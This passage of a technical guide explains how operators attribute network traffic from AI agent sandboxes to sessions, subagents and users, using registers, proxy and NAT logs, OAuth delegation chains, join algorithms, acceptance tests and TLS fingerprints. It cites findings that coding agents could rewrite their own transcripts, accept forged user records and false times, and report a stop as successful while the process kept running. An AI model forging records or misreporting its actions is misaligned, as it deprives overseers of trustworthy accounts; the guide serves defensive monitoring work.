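| Start and end | Control service | From the platform's own clock |

The register should take the model version from the reply because a request often contains only a general name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft format for monitoring data, has separate fields for the requested model, such as "gpt-4", and the model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613". If a session switches models, the register needs to show both versions and when each was used.

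The agent should write none of these fields. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in containers and found that each agent wrote its own transcript to a file. With permission checks off, two of the three could rewrite that file. All three accepted a forged record as a message from the user when they resumed a saved session. A register compiled from transcripts could therefore attribute a request to a user who never made it. The agents also accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, so the start and end times shouldn't come from them either. An operator who wants the agent's own account of its task can record it in a separate column, marked as a claim.

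The control service should write the session's row before it opens the sandbox's network. When the session ends, it should close the network, stop the processes and then write the end time. If the service crashes partway through either sequence, the row covers slightly more time than the session used, and the operator can correct it before anyone else gets the slot. If the service opened the network before writing the row, a connection could leave the sandbox before any row covered it.

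In the running example, the register has these rows for slot 159:

| Field | Earlier row | Later row |
|---|---|---|
| Session | S-17 | S-18 |
| Sandbox | sbx-2290 | sbx-2291 |
| Address | 10.20.0.160 | 10.20.0.160 |
| Proxy credential | None (layout A has no proxy) | None |
| Parent session | None | None |
| Task | T-5511 | T-5512 |
| User | u-c41d | u-8f3a |
| Model version | model-a-0514 | model-a-0514 |
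| Start | 13:33:05 | 14:03:05 |
| End | 14:03:04 | 14:33:04 |

The reported time falls only two seconds into the later row, so the operator has to check the clocks before choosing between the two users.

### When sandboxes and sessions don't match

Starting a sandbox takes time, so many platforms keep a warm pool of sandboxes running. A waiting sandbox may use the network, for example to fetch updates, so the register should have a row for this period too, with "pool" in place of a session. Otherwise an investigator may attribute the update traffic to the first session that claims the sandbox, or mark it as unattributed and waste time trying to trace it.

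The control service should write a session's row when the session claims the sandbox. In simedw's design, the control service also sends the proxy its settings at that moment. If the sandbox then goes back into the pool, the next session needs its own row, even if the same user started both.

**Snapshots and forks.** If a platform saves a session's sandbox overnight and restores it in the morning, the session is still the same one, but it needs a second row because the sandbox's address and host may have changed. A platform may also restore several copies of a snapshot side by side to try different approaches from the same point. Each copy continues with its own transcript, so the copies are separate sessions with a common parent. Each copy's row needs a new sandbox ID and a field for the snapshot it came from.

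Programs in a restored copy still have the old session ID in memory and will keep writing it to their logs. Two copies may also generate the same supposedly random IDs, because both start from the same saved state. The register's entry has to take precedence over these IDs because it is written from outside the sandbox.

**One session in several sandboxes.** An agent may run code in one sandbox and a browser in another, or split a test run across ten sandboxes at once. Each sandbox gets a row with the same session ID. Tracing a complaint works as usual, since each flow leads to one row. But an operator who starts from the session has to collect all of its rows, and a register that allows only one sandbox per session would leave out most of the session's traffic.

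A server or download that an agent starts can keep running after the agent has finished. Li and colleagues found that one coding agent's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Another agent's task IDs referred to a wrapper program, not to the process doing the work. The session end time in the agent's own records is therefore a poor end time for the register.

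Destroying the sandbox ends every process in it. To keep the sandbox, the platform can instead stop every process in its control group, including those whose parent has exited. If a user wants a process to continue, such as a web server they are still testing, the platform should keep the row open, note in it that the agent has stopped, and not assign the sandbox another session.

**Scheduled runs.** No user is present when a timer starts a session. Kasselman and colleagues allow for this by letting an agent act for a user, for a system or on its own behalf. In an IETF draft on transaction tokens for agents, an agent operating independently is listed in the field that normally names the user. That is accurate, but the field then doesn't identify a person an investigator could question.

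When a schedule starts a session, the register should record that, along with the schedule's ID, the person who created it and whoever last changed it. Leaving the user field empty would be better than filling it with the user who logged in most recently. Agents can create schedules too, and Li and colleagues found that a scheduled task in one coding agent persisted when a session resumed. If S-18 sets a timer that starts a new session on Thursday, the new session's parent is S-18, so the operator can still trace it to u-8f3a.

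### Several subagents in one sandbox

A main agent often hands parts of its task to subagents, which may all work in the same sandbox. Suppose S-18 starts two subagents, S-18a and S-18b. All three share an interface, an address and a block of ports, so an observer outside the sandbox can't tell their packets apart. Their permissions don't distinguish them either. In all 45 runs of Li and colleagues' tests, a subagent could write outside its workspace exactly when its parent could.

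On a platform with a proxy, the operator can give each subagent its own credential. The harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls, puts S-18a's token in the environment of S-18a's commands and does the same for S-18b. This works as long as neither subagent uses the other's token, but Li and colleagues found that, under all three coding agents, a process could read the environment variables of another process under the same user account. Running each subagent under a separate Linux account makes the tokens harder to take. The proxy's check against the interface won't detect a token copied within a sandbox, because both subagents' tokens arrive through the same interface.

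Control groups avoid the need for a secret. The harness starts each subagent's commands in a separate group, and the host's connection logger records which group made each connection. The agent must have no permission to move processes between groups. The method has three limits:

- It doesn't work from the host with gVisor or a microVM.
- If the subagents share a helper program, such as one browser, its connections come from the helper's group whichever subagent asked for the page.
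- Some subagents aren't separate processes at all. OpenTelemetry gives LangChain and CrewAI as examples of frameworks whose agents run inside one process. Requests that such a process makes directly all come from the same group.

#### Passing a trace identifier along

Trace identifiers can separate requests even within one process. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard for following a request through several programs, defines a header called `traceparent`. This is one of its examples:

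```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two digits are the version. The next 32 are the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole operation. The next 16 are the parent ID, which identifies the caller's current step and changes at each hop. The last two are flags, one of which indicates whether the caller may have recorded the step.

A platform could generate one trace ID for task T-5512 and store it in the register. When S-18 calls a subagent, the harness records a span, which is a log entry for one step with a start, an end and an ID. OpenTelemetry's draft has a span type for this, `invoke_agent`, with a field for the agent's ID and a conversation field that can hold the session ID. If the subagent then sends the span's ID in a request header and the proxy logs that header, the operator can match the request to the subagent. Tracing systems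 often record only a sample of operations, so the operator has to record every `invoke_agent` span, or some IDs in the proxy log will have no matching span.

The main weakness is that the header doesn't cover all traffic. An agent framework may add it to its own requests, but ordinary command-line programs such as Git normally don't. Without interception, the proxy can read only a `traceparent` on the CONNECT request, which describes only the step that opened the tunnel. If S-18a opens a tunnel and S-18b reuses it, the proxy logs all the tunnel's traffic under S-18a. OpenClaw's agent gateway handles the same problem on long-lived connections by requiring a fresh `traceparent` for each request.

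The client also writes the header, and W3C warns that callers can forge matching trace IDs. OpenClaw's gateway accepts the field only after the caller has authenticated, and ignores it when deciding what the caller may do. Similarly, operators attributing flows can use a trace ID to help choose among the sessions in a sandbox they have already identified, but should never use it to identify the sandbox.

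#### When the answer is a set

Sometimes none of these methods separates the subagents. The operator can then accurately attribute a connection from sbx-2291 only to the set S-18, S-18a and S-18b, so it remains an unattributed flow at the session level. The operator can still name the task and user, because all three sessions share them. That is usually enough to answer a complaint, but not to find the faulty step.

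The result is much less useful if the sessions in a sandbox belong to different users, since the set then includes people who had nothing to do with the connection. Platforms should let sessions share a sandbox only when they have the same task and user.

Attributing a flow to the correct session can still leave out other sessions that contributed to it. If S-18a downloads a customer list and S-18b uploads it somewhere, the upload belongs to S-18b, but S-18a supplied the data. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes that when agents jointly produce an outcome, an investigator should recover the relevant part of the network of agents, since there is no single chain to follow.

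### Three different people behind one flow

"User" can mean the person who started the session, the account that paid for it, or the person whose upstream credential the agent used. These are often different. Suppose a contractor starts S-18 on a company's account, and the platform gives the sandbox a repository key that belongs to the company's lead engineer. If S-18b deletes a branch, the deletion will appear in the repository's log under the lead engineer's name, and the invoice will go to the company. Only the register can show that the contractor started the session, so it needs a separate field for each of the three.

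*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, also requires separating the agent from the user it acts for. Every log entry would list the principal, planner, executor, tool and authorisation separately.

The upstream token affects how much of this the outside service can record. OAuth, a standard for letting programs act with a user's permission, has two ways to represent an agent. Under impersonation, the token names only the user, so the service's log does too. Under delegation, the token names the user in the `sub` field and the agent in the `act` field. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the company's sign-on service adds the agent's name when it issues the token, so the agent doesn't have to identify itself. Delegation is better for attribution wherever the outside service supports it.

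IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* represents a longer chain by putting one `act` inside another. The register can borrow that format. For the subagent S-18b, part of the row might be:

```json
{
  "session": "S-18b",
  "parent_session": "S-18",
  "sandbox": "sbx-2291",
  "task": "T-5512",
  "paying_account": "acct-0031",
  "upstream_key": { "id": "K-91", "owner": "u-27c0" },
  "delegation": {
    "sub": "u-8f3a",
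    "act": {
      "sub": "S-18b",
      "act": { "sub": "S-18" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` is the current actor, S-18b, and the `act` inside it is the session that delegated the work, S-18. Both act for the contractor, u-8f3a. The lead engineer, u-27c0, owns the key but is not in the chain because they did not ask for the work.

Of the actors listed in a token, a service considers only the current one when deciding what to allow. The standard describes earlier actors as informational and doesn't define how a recipient should validate the chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to fill that gap. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth handles a single handover well, but no protocol can prove which person authorised an action after three or four handovers.

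This matters less on a single platform, where the control service wrote each parent field itself when it created S-18 and S-18b. Attribution is harder when an agent passes work to an agent at another company. The second agent's connections leave from the other company's addresses, and *AI Identity* finds no standard that makes the two companies' logs consistent or even gives them compatible formats. An operator can at least log the request it sent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log event for such calls, with the caller, the recipient, the task and IDs for the current step, the calling step and the whole workflow. If both companies keep the workflow ID, they can match their records later.

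### The personal data in the register

A row recording that u-8f3a ran a task from 14:03 to 14:33 reveals little by itself. Joining such rows to the proxy log produces a list of every site an agent visited for one person, possibly over years. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) address a similar problem in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, since an agent's reasoning and browser history are useful for explaining an incident but also sensitive. They propose that companies retain such records and make them available to investigators on request.

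The register doesn't need to contain names. In the example, u-8f3a is a pseudonym, and a separate table links it to a person. If different staff control that table, with a different encryption key, an engineer can trace a complaint to u-8f3a, stop the session and check what else it did without learning who the contractor is. If the case requires a name, someone with access to the table looks it up, and the system logs the lookup. A thief who copies only the register and the network logs can see the activity but not the names of the people involved.

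The pseudonym should be random. A plain hash of an email address gives little protection, because anyone with a staff list can hash every address on it and compare the results. If several services need to produce the same pseudonym without sharing a table, they can use a keyed hash and store its secret key separately from the logs. Destroying the key later makes the old pseudonyms much harder to connect to people, but the operator can then no longer trace late complaints to a user, so the operator has to keep the key for as long as such complaints are likely to arrive.

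A task description may contain a patient's name or home address, so the register should hold only the task's ID. The IETF's token standard advises putting only the necessary data in a token, which may mean identifying the user only by a pseudonym. W3C forbids personal information in trace headers and also notes that an outside service can use a trace ID to link requests from the same operation. An intercepting proxy can prevent this linking by replacing the ID before a request leaves and logging the old and new values together.

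Even with pseudonyms, anyone who reads the proxy log can guess who u-8f3a is if that user's agent regularly opens a repository named after its owner. Separate keys also slow down an urgent investigation if the only person with access is on holiday. The operator can reduce that risk by giving two or three people access and practising the lookup. For complete logs, Surapani and colleagues also recommend measures including encryption of selected fields, access limited to stated purposes and managed retention. These are worth applying to the proxy log first because it holds the more revealing data.

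## Joining the records and measuring the errors

An operator tracing port 41873 may have to search the NAT's records, a proxy log, the history of sandbox addresses and the session register. To join these records, the operator works inward from one to the next, matching the fields they share, usually an address, a port and a time, until a match identifies the session. Someone could do this by hand for a single complaint, but a program is better because the operator can also run it on connections whose source is known and count its mistakes.

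### The join as an algorithm

The program starts with the five-tuple as the outside site recorded it, the time, and an estimate of how far the site's clock might differ from the operator's.

```
attribute(tuple, time, clock_error):
    t = to_utc(time)
    candidates = [(tuple, t - clock_error, t + clock_error)]
    gap = false

    for log in (NAT log, proxy log), skipping any the path lacks:
        found = []
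        for (tuple, from, to) in candidates:
            if log lost records between from and to: gap = true
            for r in log where r.outer matches tuple
                         and r was open between from and to:
                found.add(r.inner,
                          max(from, r.start - skew),
                          min(to, r.end + skew))
        candidates = found

    sessions = {}
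    for (inner, from, to) in candidates:
        for box in sandboxes that held inner between from and to:
            sessions.add(register rows for box between from and to)

    if sessions is empty:              return NONE
    if one session and gap is false:   return that session
    return SET(sessions)
```

`r.outer` is the connection on the outside of the NAT or proxy, and `r.inner` is the same connection on the inside. For a proxy, `r.inner` also includes the sandbox's verified ID, which saves looking up an address. `skew` is the largest difference between the operator's own clocks. With fixed port blocks, arithmetic can replace the NAT search, but it doesn't narrow the time window.

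The program looks for connections that were open during the window, rather than ones with matching start times, because a site may report a request sent an hour after the connection opened. It also keeps every candidate, because picking the closest match in time would nearly always return a session, and an investigator couldn't tell which results were guesses. If a log lost records, the program returns even a single remaining session as a set of candidates, since the missing records might have added others.

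### Two users, one second apart

Determining which event each timestamp marks is harder than converting the timestamps to UTC. By default, Squid, an open-source web proxy, stamps each log line with the time it wrote the line. If a tunnel stayed open for six hours, its timestamp is six hours after the connection began. The line also contains the duration in milliseconds, so the program joining the records can subtract it to get the start time, or the operator can configure Squid to log the start time directly.

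In the running example, the port arithmetic gives slot 159, and the site reported a time of 14:03:07. The register lists S-17 in that slot until 14:03:04 and S-18 from 14:03:05.

| Clock error | Window | Sessions in the window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14:03:06 to 14:03:08 | S-18 | S-18, task T-5512, user u-8f3a |
| 5 seconds | 14:03:02 to 14:03:12 | S-17 and S-18 | A set, with two different users |

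The result changes once the error reaches three seconds. With an error of five seconds, the operator should not name either user on this evidence. S-18 covers more of the window, but choosing it for that reason would be a guess.

An operator who also keeps a translation record for each connection can narrow the search window. The record for port 41873 begins at 14:03:06.912 on the NAT's clock. If the operator's clocks agree to within a tenth of a second, the window now starts at 14:03:06.812, which excludes S-17 even though the site's clock might be five seconds off. This works only if no other mapping used the port during the original window. If the site's clock had been four seconds fast and the only mapping had run from 14:03:03.0 to 14:03:03.5, the same search would have returned S-17.

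A complaint that lists several connections lets the operator estimate the site's clock error. If the site's times are all about four seconds later than the matching translation records, its clock is probably four seconds fast, and the operator can subtract the difference and use a narrower time window. The operator also needs to synchronise its own clocks continuously and log their measured error, because no one will remember it later. Donley and colleagues call accurate timekeeping vital to tracing a user.

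### What a missing source port costs

Many web servers log the client's address but not its port. Without the port, the operator has to consider every connection to that site from the shared address at about the right time. The expected number is the number of sandboxes, times how often each one connects, times the length of the window. If 252 sandboxes each contact the site once a minute, a window of plus or minus 5 seconds contains:

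```
252 sandboxes * (1/60 connection a second) * 10 seconds = 42 connections
```

A guess would be right about one time in 42. Clocks accurate to within one second would still leave about eight candidates, and even perfect clocks would leave about four if the site records only whole seconds.

Flows to popular package registries and code-hosting sites are the hardest to attribute because many sandboxes contact them. If only one sandbox contacted an obscure site on a given day, the destination and date are enough to identify the sandbox, provided the flow records are complete.

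Several linked connections can also make up for a missing port. Suppose the site knows that the same login made four requests at different times. A ten-second window matches one sandbox in six, so if the sandboxes' timing is independent, an average of about 0.2 of the other 251 sandboxes would match all four windows by chance. Scheduled jobs break that assumption, because sandboxes that all check a site on the minute will repeatedly fall into the same windows.

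### The proxy's outbound port

In layout B, the NAT's record leads back only to the proxy's own connection. For example, the record might link public port 31877 to port 52114 on the proxy, 10.40.0.5. Every sandbox's traffic has that address, so only port 52114 distinguishes this connection from the rest. The proxy must therefore log its outbound address and port on the same line as the client's identity.

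The default log formats of Squid and Envoy, another widely used open-source proxy, both omit the outbound port. Squid's also omits the client's port. Envoy's *Access logging* and Squid's manual list the fields to add:

| What to log | Envoy | Squid |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's outbound address and port | `%UPSTREAM_LOCAL_ADDRESS%` | `%<la` and `%<lp` |
| Destination address and port | `%UPSTREAM_REMOTE_ADDRESS%` | `%<a` and `%<p` |
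| Sandbox's address and port | `%DOWNSTREAM_DIRECT_REMOTE_ADDRESS%` | `%>a` and `%>p` |
| Listener that accepted the connection | `%DOWNSTREAM_DIRECT_LOCAL_ADDRESS%` | `%>la` and `%>lp` |
| Identity from a certificate | `%DOWNSTREAM_PEER_URI_SAN%` | `%ssl::>cert_subject` |
| Identity from a proxy credential | `%DYNAMIC_METADATA(...)%`, if a filter stores it | `%ul` or `%ue` |
| Start time | `%START_TIME%` | `%tS` |
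| Time of writing | `%EMIT_TIME%` | `%ts.%03tu` |
| ID for the entry | `%STREAM_ID%` | `%sn` |

Some of these fields are easy to confuse with others that would cause attribution errors. Envoy's `%DOWNSTREAM_REMOTE_ADDRESS%` may come from an X-Forwarded-For header, which a sandbox can forge. `%DOWNSTREAM_DIRECT_REMOTE_ADDRESS%` is always the address of the machine that connected. Behind a load balancer, that is the balancer's address, so the operator needs both fields.

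In Squid, `%ul` is the user name from authentication. This works for Anthropic's arrangement, in which the user name is the container ID. In V7's arrangement, the user name is always "x" and the token is the password, so every log line would show the same name. Squid's `%credentials` field would distinguish the sandboxes, but for this kind of login it contains the password, so every token would end up in the log. It is safer to have a helper program check the token and return the sandbox ID as a user name, which Squid logs as `%ue`.

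The destination's address matters because a site can have many addresses. Triplett (2012), in *IP address of the remote host accessed via squid in version 3.2*, describes a customer who couldn't match Squid's log to a firewall's. Squid had logged the host name and the firewall only an address, and a later lookup of the name might have returned a different address.

Ports can also link the logs of two chained proxies. In *Local port number logging woes*, an exchange with Jeffries (2015), a Squid user describes matching the first proxy's outbound port to the second proxy's client port, along with the URL and the time. Some entries had a dash instead of a port because Squid had answered from its cache and made no onward connection. Others had a zero, which could mean that the connection was never completed. The join program should recognise both values, or it will report evidence as missing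 when little or none existed.

Retries cause an error that is harder to notice. Squid logs the port of the last connection it tried, so a complaint about an earlier attempt will not match the log entry. Envoy can write an entry for every attempt.

### Several sessions in one connection

A tunnel that the proxy doesn't decrypt has its own connection to the site. When the proxy handles the HTTP requests itself, because they are unencrypted or it intercepts them, it can reuse connections. According to Envoy's *Connection pooling*, an HTTP/1.1 connection carries one request at a time, and the next request may come from a different client. An HTTP/2 or HTTP/3 connection can carry many requests at once, so a pool without limits needs only one connection per site.

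Suppose three sessions call the same data service through an intercepting proxy, which sends all their requests from port 52114 over a connection that stays open from 09:00 to 11:30. The NAT has one translation record and the site's firewall has one flow. A complaint that gives only the port and a time matches every session that was using the connection at that time. According to Squid's documentation, some of these connections persist for hours or even days unless the operator limits them.

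One session's requests can also spread over several connections. In *Session stickiness over TCP connection*, vicky k (2024) asked whether Envoy would keep requests with the same cookie on one connection, and Yan Avlasov replied that Envoy picks a connection for each request. The program therefore can't attribute all of a connection's traffic to the session that opened it.

One remedy is to give each client its own pool. Envoy's `connection_pool_per_downstream_connection` setting, described in *Cluster configuration (proto)*, creates a separate pool for every connection a client makes to the proxy. This opens more connections to the site, and they outlast the client's, as Pawan-Bishnoi (2024) complains in *connection_pool_per_downstream_connection*. Envoy can also separate pools by a value that a filter attaches to the client's connection. If that value is the session ID, all of a session's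 connections can share a pool without mixing with anyone else's. Each of Envoy's worker threads has its own pools, so 252 sessions on eight threads might still need up to 2,016 HTTP/2 connections to one site.

The other remedy is to leave the pools shared and attribute each request. The proxy logs each request's session, method, path, time and outbound port.

| | Separate pools | Attribution by request |
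|---|---|---|
| A public port and time identify | One session | Every session using the connection at that time |
| The complaint must include | Address, port and time | The same, plus a path, request ID or other detail of the request |
| Main cost | More connections, encryption handshakes and NAT ports | A log entry for every request |
| Bytes | The flow's total belongs to one session | The proxy must count bytes for each request |
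| Fails when | A load balancer merges sandboxes before the proxy | Two sessions send the same request at the same moment |

Request logs are worth having whether pools are separate or shared. Separate pools are worth the extra connections for sites the operator doesn't control, because their complaints may contain only a port. A shared pool is fine for the model provider's own service, where both sides can log a request ID. Envoy's `%STREAM_ID%` should match the X-Request-ID header, so a site that records that header can quote the ID and the operator doesn't have to search for the request.

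The program should match each request to the connection that was open when the proxy sent the request. The log records when the request began, which may be two hours after the NAT created the mapping for that connection.

### Reused ports, late records and lost ones

A busy proxy reuses ports quickly. Linux by default has about 28,000 ports for outgoing connections, so a proxy that opens 100 connections a second to one site uses them all in under five minutes. The program therefore has to compare the protocol, destination and time as well as the port, as it does with a NAT's shared pool.

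Connection IDs can repeat too. Envoy's can recur after a restart or on another instance, though its stream IDs are expected to stay unique. Squid's connection IDs overlap between its worker processes. If the program uses connection IDs to link entries, it should combine them with the host, the process and the process's start time.

**Long connections.** According to Envoy's *Access logging*, the proxy by default logs a TCP connection or HTTP stream only when it ends. nginx, another proxy and web server, has the same limitation for TCP connections. In *Log new connections immediately when established*, pgassmann wanted earlier entries to match open connections with events elsewhere. If the proxy crashes before a connection ends, it may never log that connection.

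Envoy can also log at the start and at regular intervals. An entry written when the request first arrives is too early to include the outbound port, so the operator needs a later start event. For TCP, this is when Envoy successfully connects to the site, and for HTTP, when it assigns the request to an outgoing connection. One connection then has several entries, which the program must merge before it counts connections or adds up bytes.

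**Sampling.** Some network equipment records only one packet in every thousand to reduce its workload. At that rate, a connection of 20 packets has about a 2% chance of leaving any record, and one of 1,000 packets has a 63% chance. Sampled records are good for estimating total traffic, but they can't establish that a sandbox never contacted a site, and they probably wouldn't include a small upload of stolen passwords.

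The Linux Foundation's *Datadog Uses eBPF to Improve Network Observability Accuracy and Performance* describes two ways Datadog's monitoring software lost data. The software read updates from the kernel's connection table, but this took so much processing on busy hosts that the engineers limited the rate at which it read them. It discarded updates above that limit, which left some connections without a translated address. It also missed short-lived processes because it checked for running containers only periodically. Datadog moved both jobs to eBPF, which cut processor use by about 35% for connection tracking but raised it for process tracking.

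The join has to account for such losses. AWS flow logs mark an interval NODATA if there was no traffic and SKIPDATA if records were lost. One SKIPDATA line can stand for several missing flows, so counting those lines doesn't give the number of flows lost. Squid's `%sn` numbers its log lines, so a gap in the sequence can reveal missing ones.

It is better to delay records than to discard them. InfoQ's *How Netflix Scaled Its Real-Time Service Map* (2026) reports that when the later stages of Netflix's current pipeline fall behind, they read more slowly from Kafka, a message queue system, and the records wait there.

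Delay does little harm if each record already includes the identity. Netflix fixed its misattributed flows largely by moving the lookup to the hosts. Each host now identifies its own workload when it captures a flow, and sends the identity with the flow's start and end times, according to sysdesign-wiki. The central collector uses those times to work out who held an address at any moment. It waits one minute for other hosts' reports, retries, and leaves the flow unattributed if that fails, as sysdesign-wiki notes. A sandbox host can likewise write the sandbox ID into each flow record, so that only the register lookup remains.

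AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026) announces a similar feature. Flow records can now include the labels customers put on a machine or network interface, and the next interface on the path, such as a NAT gateway. This metadata would identify a sandbox only if each sandbox had its own machine or interface. The label should be the sandbox ID, which never changes, rather than the session, because a late update to a session label would recreate Netflix's original problem.

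### An acceptance test

An operator can't estimate the join's accuracy from ordinary traffic, because nobody knows the right answers. The test has to create connections whose source is known by other means:

1. Start test sessions through the normal control service, in ordinary sandboxes.
2. Have each session connect to a server that the operator runs outside the platform, and send a random label. Store the list of labels and sessions where the join program can't read it.
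3. On the server, log the public address, port, time, byte count and label of each connection.
4. Give the join program everything except the byte counts and labels.
5. Compare its answers with the stored list.

Netflix checked its new system in a similar way. According to sysdesign-wiki, the engineers chose Zuul because it was large and they could establish its dependencies without the flow logs. They found no misattributed flows over two weeks. This is strong evidence for the new design, but a sandbox platform needs a finer test. The check could have missed a flow credited to the wrong dependency if Zuul also used that service, and two sessions on the same platform look even more alike.

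The operator should report three shares, which add up to 100%. A connection is attributed correctly if the program returns its session and nothing else, and attributed wrongly if it returns a different one. A set or no answer counts as unattributed, even if the right session is in the set. An invented test of 20,000 connections might give:

| Result | Connections | Share | Data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
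| Attributed correctly | 19,940 | 99.7% | 340 GB | 85.0% |
| Attributed wrongly | 4 | 0.02% | 0.4 GB | 0.1% |
| Unattributed | 56 | 0.28% | 59.6 GB | 14.9% |

The result looks excellent when measured by connections, but the operator can't account for about a seventh of the bytes, perhaps because a dozen large uploads were open when the proxy restarted and their final log entries never appeared. An agent copying a database out of a company would produce the same kind of large upload.

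The test needs the awkward conditions as well as the easy ones:

| Condition | How to create it | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent sessions | Fifty sandboxes fetch the same file in the same second | One session for each connection |
| Slot reuse | End one session, start another in the slot a second later, and have both connect | One session with accurate clocks; a set when the stated error spans the change |
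| Port reuse | Open and close connections until the ports repeat | One session, or a set, but never the port's previous holder alone |
| Shared connection | Several sessions call the server over HTTP/2 through an intercepting proxy with a shared pool | A set from the port; one session once the path is added |
| Proxy restart | Restart the proxy during long uploads | The right session, from the entry written at the start |
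| Lost records | Stop the log collector for a minute and discard what it missed | Unattributed |
| Wrong clock | Shift the server's reported times by five seconds and tell the program | One session or a set, but no wrong answers |

The operator should also search in the other direction, looking up every connection each test session made and comparing the list with the server's. A join that traces complaints well can still miss some of a session's connections, for example if it finds only one of the session's sandboxes.

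If a test of 3,000 independent connections finds no wrong answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. On the example platform, which handles about 12.1 million connections a day, that would be roughly 12,000 wrong answers daily. Connections from the same session aren't independent, because one bad register row misattributes all of them, so a test with many short sessions gives better evidence than one with a few busy sessions.

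Even one wrong attribution in the test deserves investigation. It's reasonable to accept a small share of unattributed flows, because an investigator can see the uncertainty and look for other evidence. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the proxy, the NAT or the way sandboxes start.

### Unattributed flows as alerts

The same program can check live traffic by trying, every few minutes, to attribute each connection that left through the public address. If it finds no session for a connection, either the logging has failed or something reached the internet by a route the operator didn't know about. Either problem needs attention before a complaint arrives.

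A flow that matches no session is usually more urgent than one that matches several. The operator may already know why two subagents share a sandbox, but a connection with no proxy entry and no register row has no such explanation. The platform's own traffic, such as log shipping, also needs register rows, or it will fill the alert queue and people will stop reading the alerts.

Alerts should depend on the number of bytes as well as connections. A burst of tiny unattributed connections after a proxy restart is probably a logging fault, while a single unattributed 5 GB upload should prompt a call to whoever is on duty. The program should wait a minute or two for late records and retry the match before raising an alert. If a connection matches a session, a TLS client fingerprint can serve as a further check on the match.

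The operator should also compare the total bytes in the joined records with the counter on the public network interface, because the join can't flag a connection that no log contains. The totals won't match exactly, since the interface also counts packet headers and retransmissions. But if the gap jumps from its usual 4% to 20%, for example, records are missing.

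## What TLS fingerprints and traffic patterns can add

Besides the logs that operators set up on proxies, NATs and hosts, encrypted traffic itself reveals something about the program that sent it, without any help from the sandbox. A client opens a TLS connection with a ClientHello message, which lists the protocol versions, encryption methods and optional features the client supports. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) explains that the client sends this message before encryption begins, so anyone on the path can read it. The lists depend mainly on the client's TLS library and settings, so a short code computed from them, called a client fingerprint, can often distinguish Chrome from a Python script.

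An egress proxy can compute the fingerprint even if it doesn't intercept traffic, because the ClientHello is the first thing the client sends through the tunnel after CONNECT. The operator can log the fingerprint next to the sandbox's ID.

### Computing a JA3 and a JA4

Here are the relevant parts of a ClientHello from Chrome. Each code is the hexadecimal number that the TLS standards or a browser maker assigned to an option:

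```
version field         0303
ciphers (15)          1301 1302 1303 c02b c02f c02c c030 cca9
                      cca8 c013 c014 009c 009d 002f 0035
extensions (16)       001b 0000 0033 0010 4469 0017 002d 000d
                      0005 0023 0012 002b ff01 000b 000a 0015
supported versions    TLS 1.3, TLS 1.2
curves                001d 0017 0018
point formats         00
signature algorithms  0403 0804 0401 0503 0805 0501 0806 0601
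protocols (ALPN)      h2, http/1.1
```

A cipher is a set of encryption algorithms, and an extension is an optional feature. Extension 0000 carries the name of the site, and 0010 carries the ALPN list, the protocols the client offers to use inside the encryption. Chrome inserts meaningless values, known as GREASE, to help ensure that servers ignore options they don't recognise. Both fingerprints and the listing omit these values.

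Salesforce published JA3 in 2017. The method takes five fields (version, ciphers, extensions, curves and point formats), writes the codes as decimal numbers in the order the client sent them, and puts hyphens between values and commas between fields. For this handshake the result, which is really a single line, is:

```
771,
4865-4866-4867-49195-49199-49196-49200-52393-52392-49171-49172-156-157-47-53,
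27-0-51-16-17513-23-45-13-5-35-18-43-65281-11-10-21,
29-23-24,
0
```

The JA3 is the 32-character MD5 hash of that line. The version, 771, means TLS 1.2, although this client prefers TLS 1.3. Newer clients keep the old number in that field for compatibility and list the versions they support in an extension.

JA4 has three parts. Peakhour, a security vendor, quotes this handshake's JA4 as the standard example from FoxIO, the company that developed the method:

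```
t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_e5627efa2ab1
```

| Piece | How to get it |
|---|---|
| t | TLS over TCP; "q" would mean QUIC, which runs over UDP |
| 13 | Highest version offered, TLS 1.3 |
| d | The client gave the site's name; "i" would mean it did not |
| 15 | Number of ciphers |
| 16 | Number of extensions |
| h2 | First protocol in the ALPN list, HTTP/2 |
| 8daaf6152771 | Sort the ciphers, hash the list with SHA-256 and keep 12 characters |
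| e5627efa2ab1 | Do the same with the extensions and signature algorithms |

For the last piece, the extensions are sorted but the signature algorithms stay in the order the client sent them. The site name and ALPN extensions are left out because the first part already covers them. The text to hash is therefore:

```
0005,000a,000b,000d,0012,0015,0017,001b,0023,002b,002d,0033,4469,ff01
_0403,0804,0401,0503,0805,0501,0806,0601
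```

Some tools can also save the unhashed lists, in a form called JA4_r, so an investigator can see which option changed between two fingerprints. The *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin* for Apache Traffic Server, a widely used proxy, logs only the hashed form.

### How Chrome's shuffling led to JA4

JA3 depends on the order of the TLS extensions. *Intent to Ship* (Adrian, 2022) announced that Chrome would start randomising that order so that servers would not come to rely on a fixed one. *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation* (Foote, Kumar and Woodson) dates the release to 20 January 2023. Firefox's TLS library also randomises the order, to make fingerprinting harder, according to *ClientHello extension permutation* (Catanzaro, 2023). Both browsers leave one extension, pre_shared_key, out of the shuffle.

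The sample handshake has 16 extensions and no pre_shared_key. Those extensions can appear in 16! (about 20.9 trillion) orders. Each order produces a different JA3, so two connections from the same copy of Chrome will almost never have the same JA3.

JA4 came out in September 2023 and solved this by sorting. Analysts can also search its three parts separately. APNIC describes someone who scans the internet and changes a single cipher each time. Every scan has a new JA3, but only the middle part of the JA4 changes, so an analyst can still follow the scanner by the other two.

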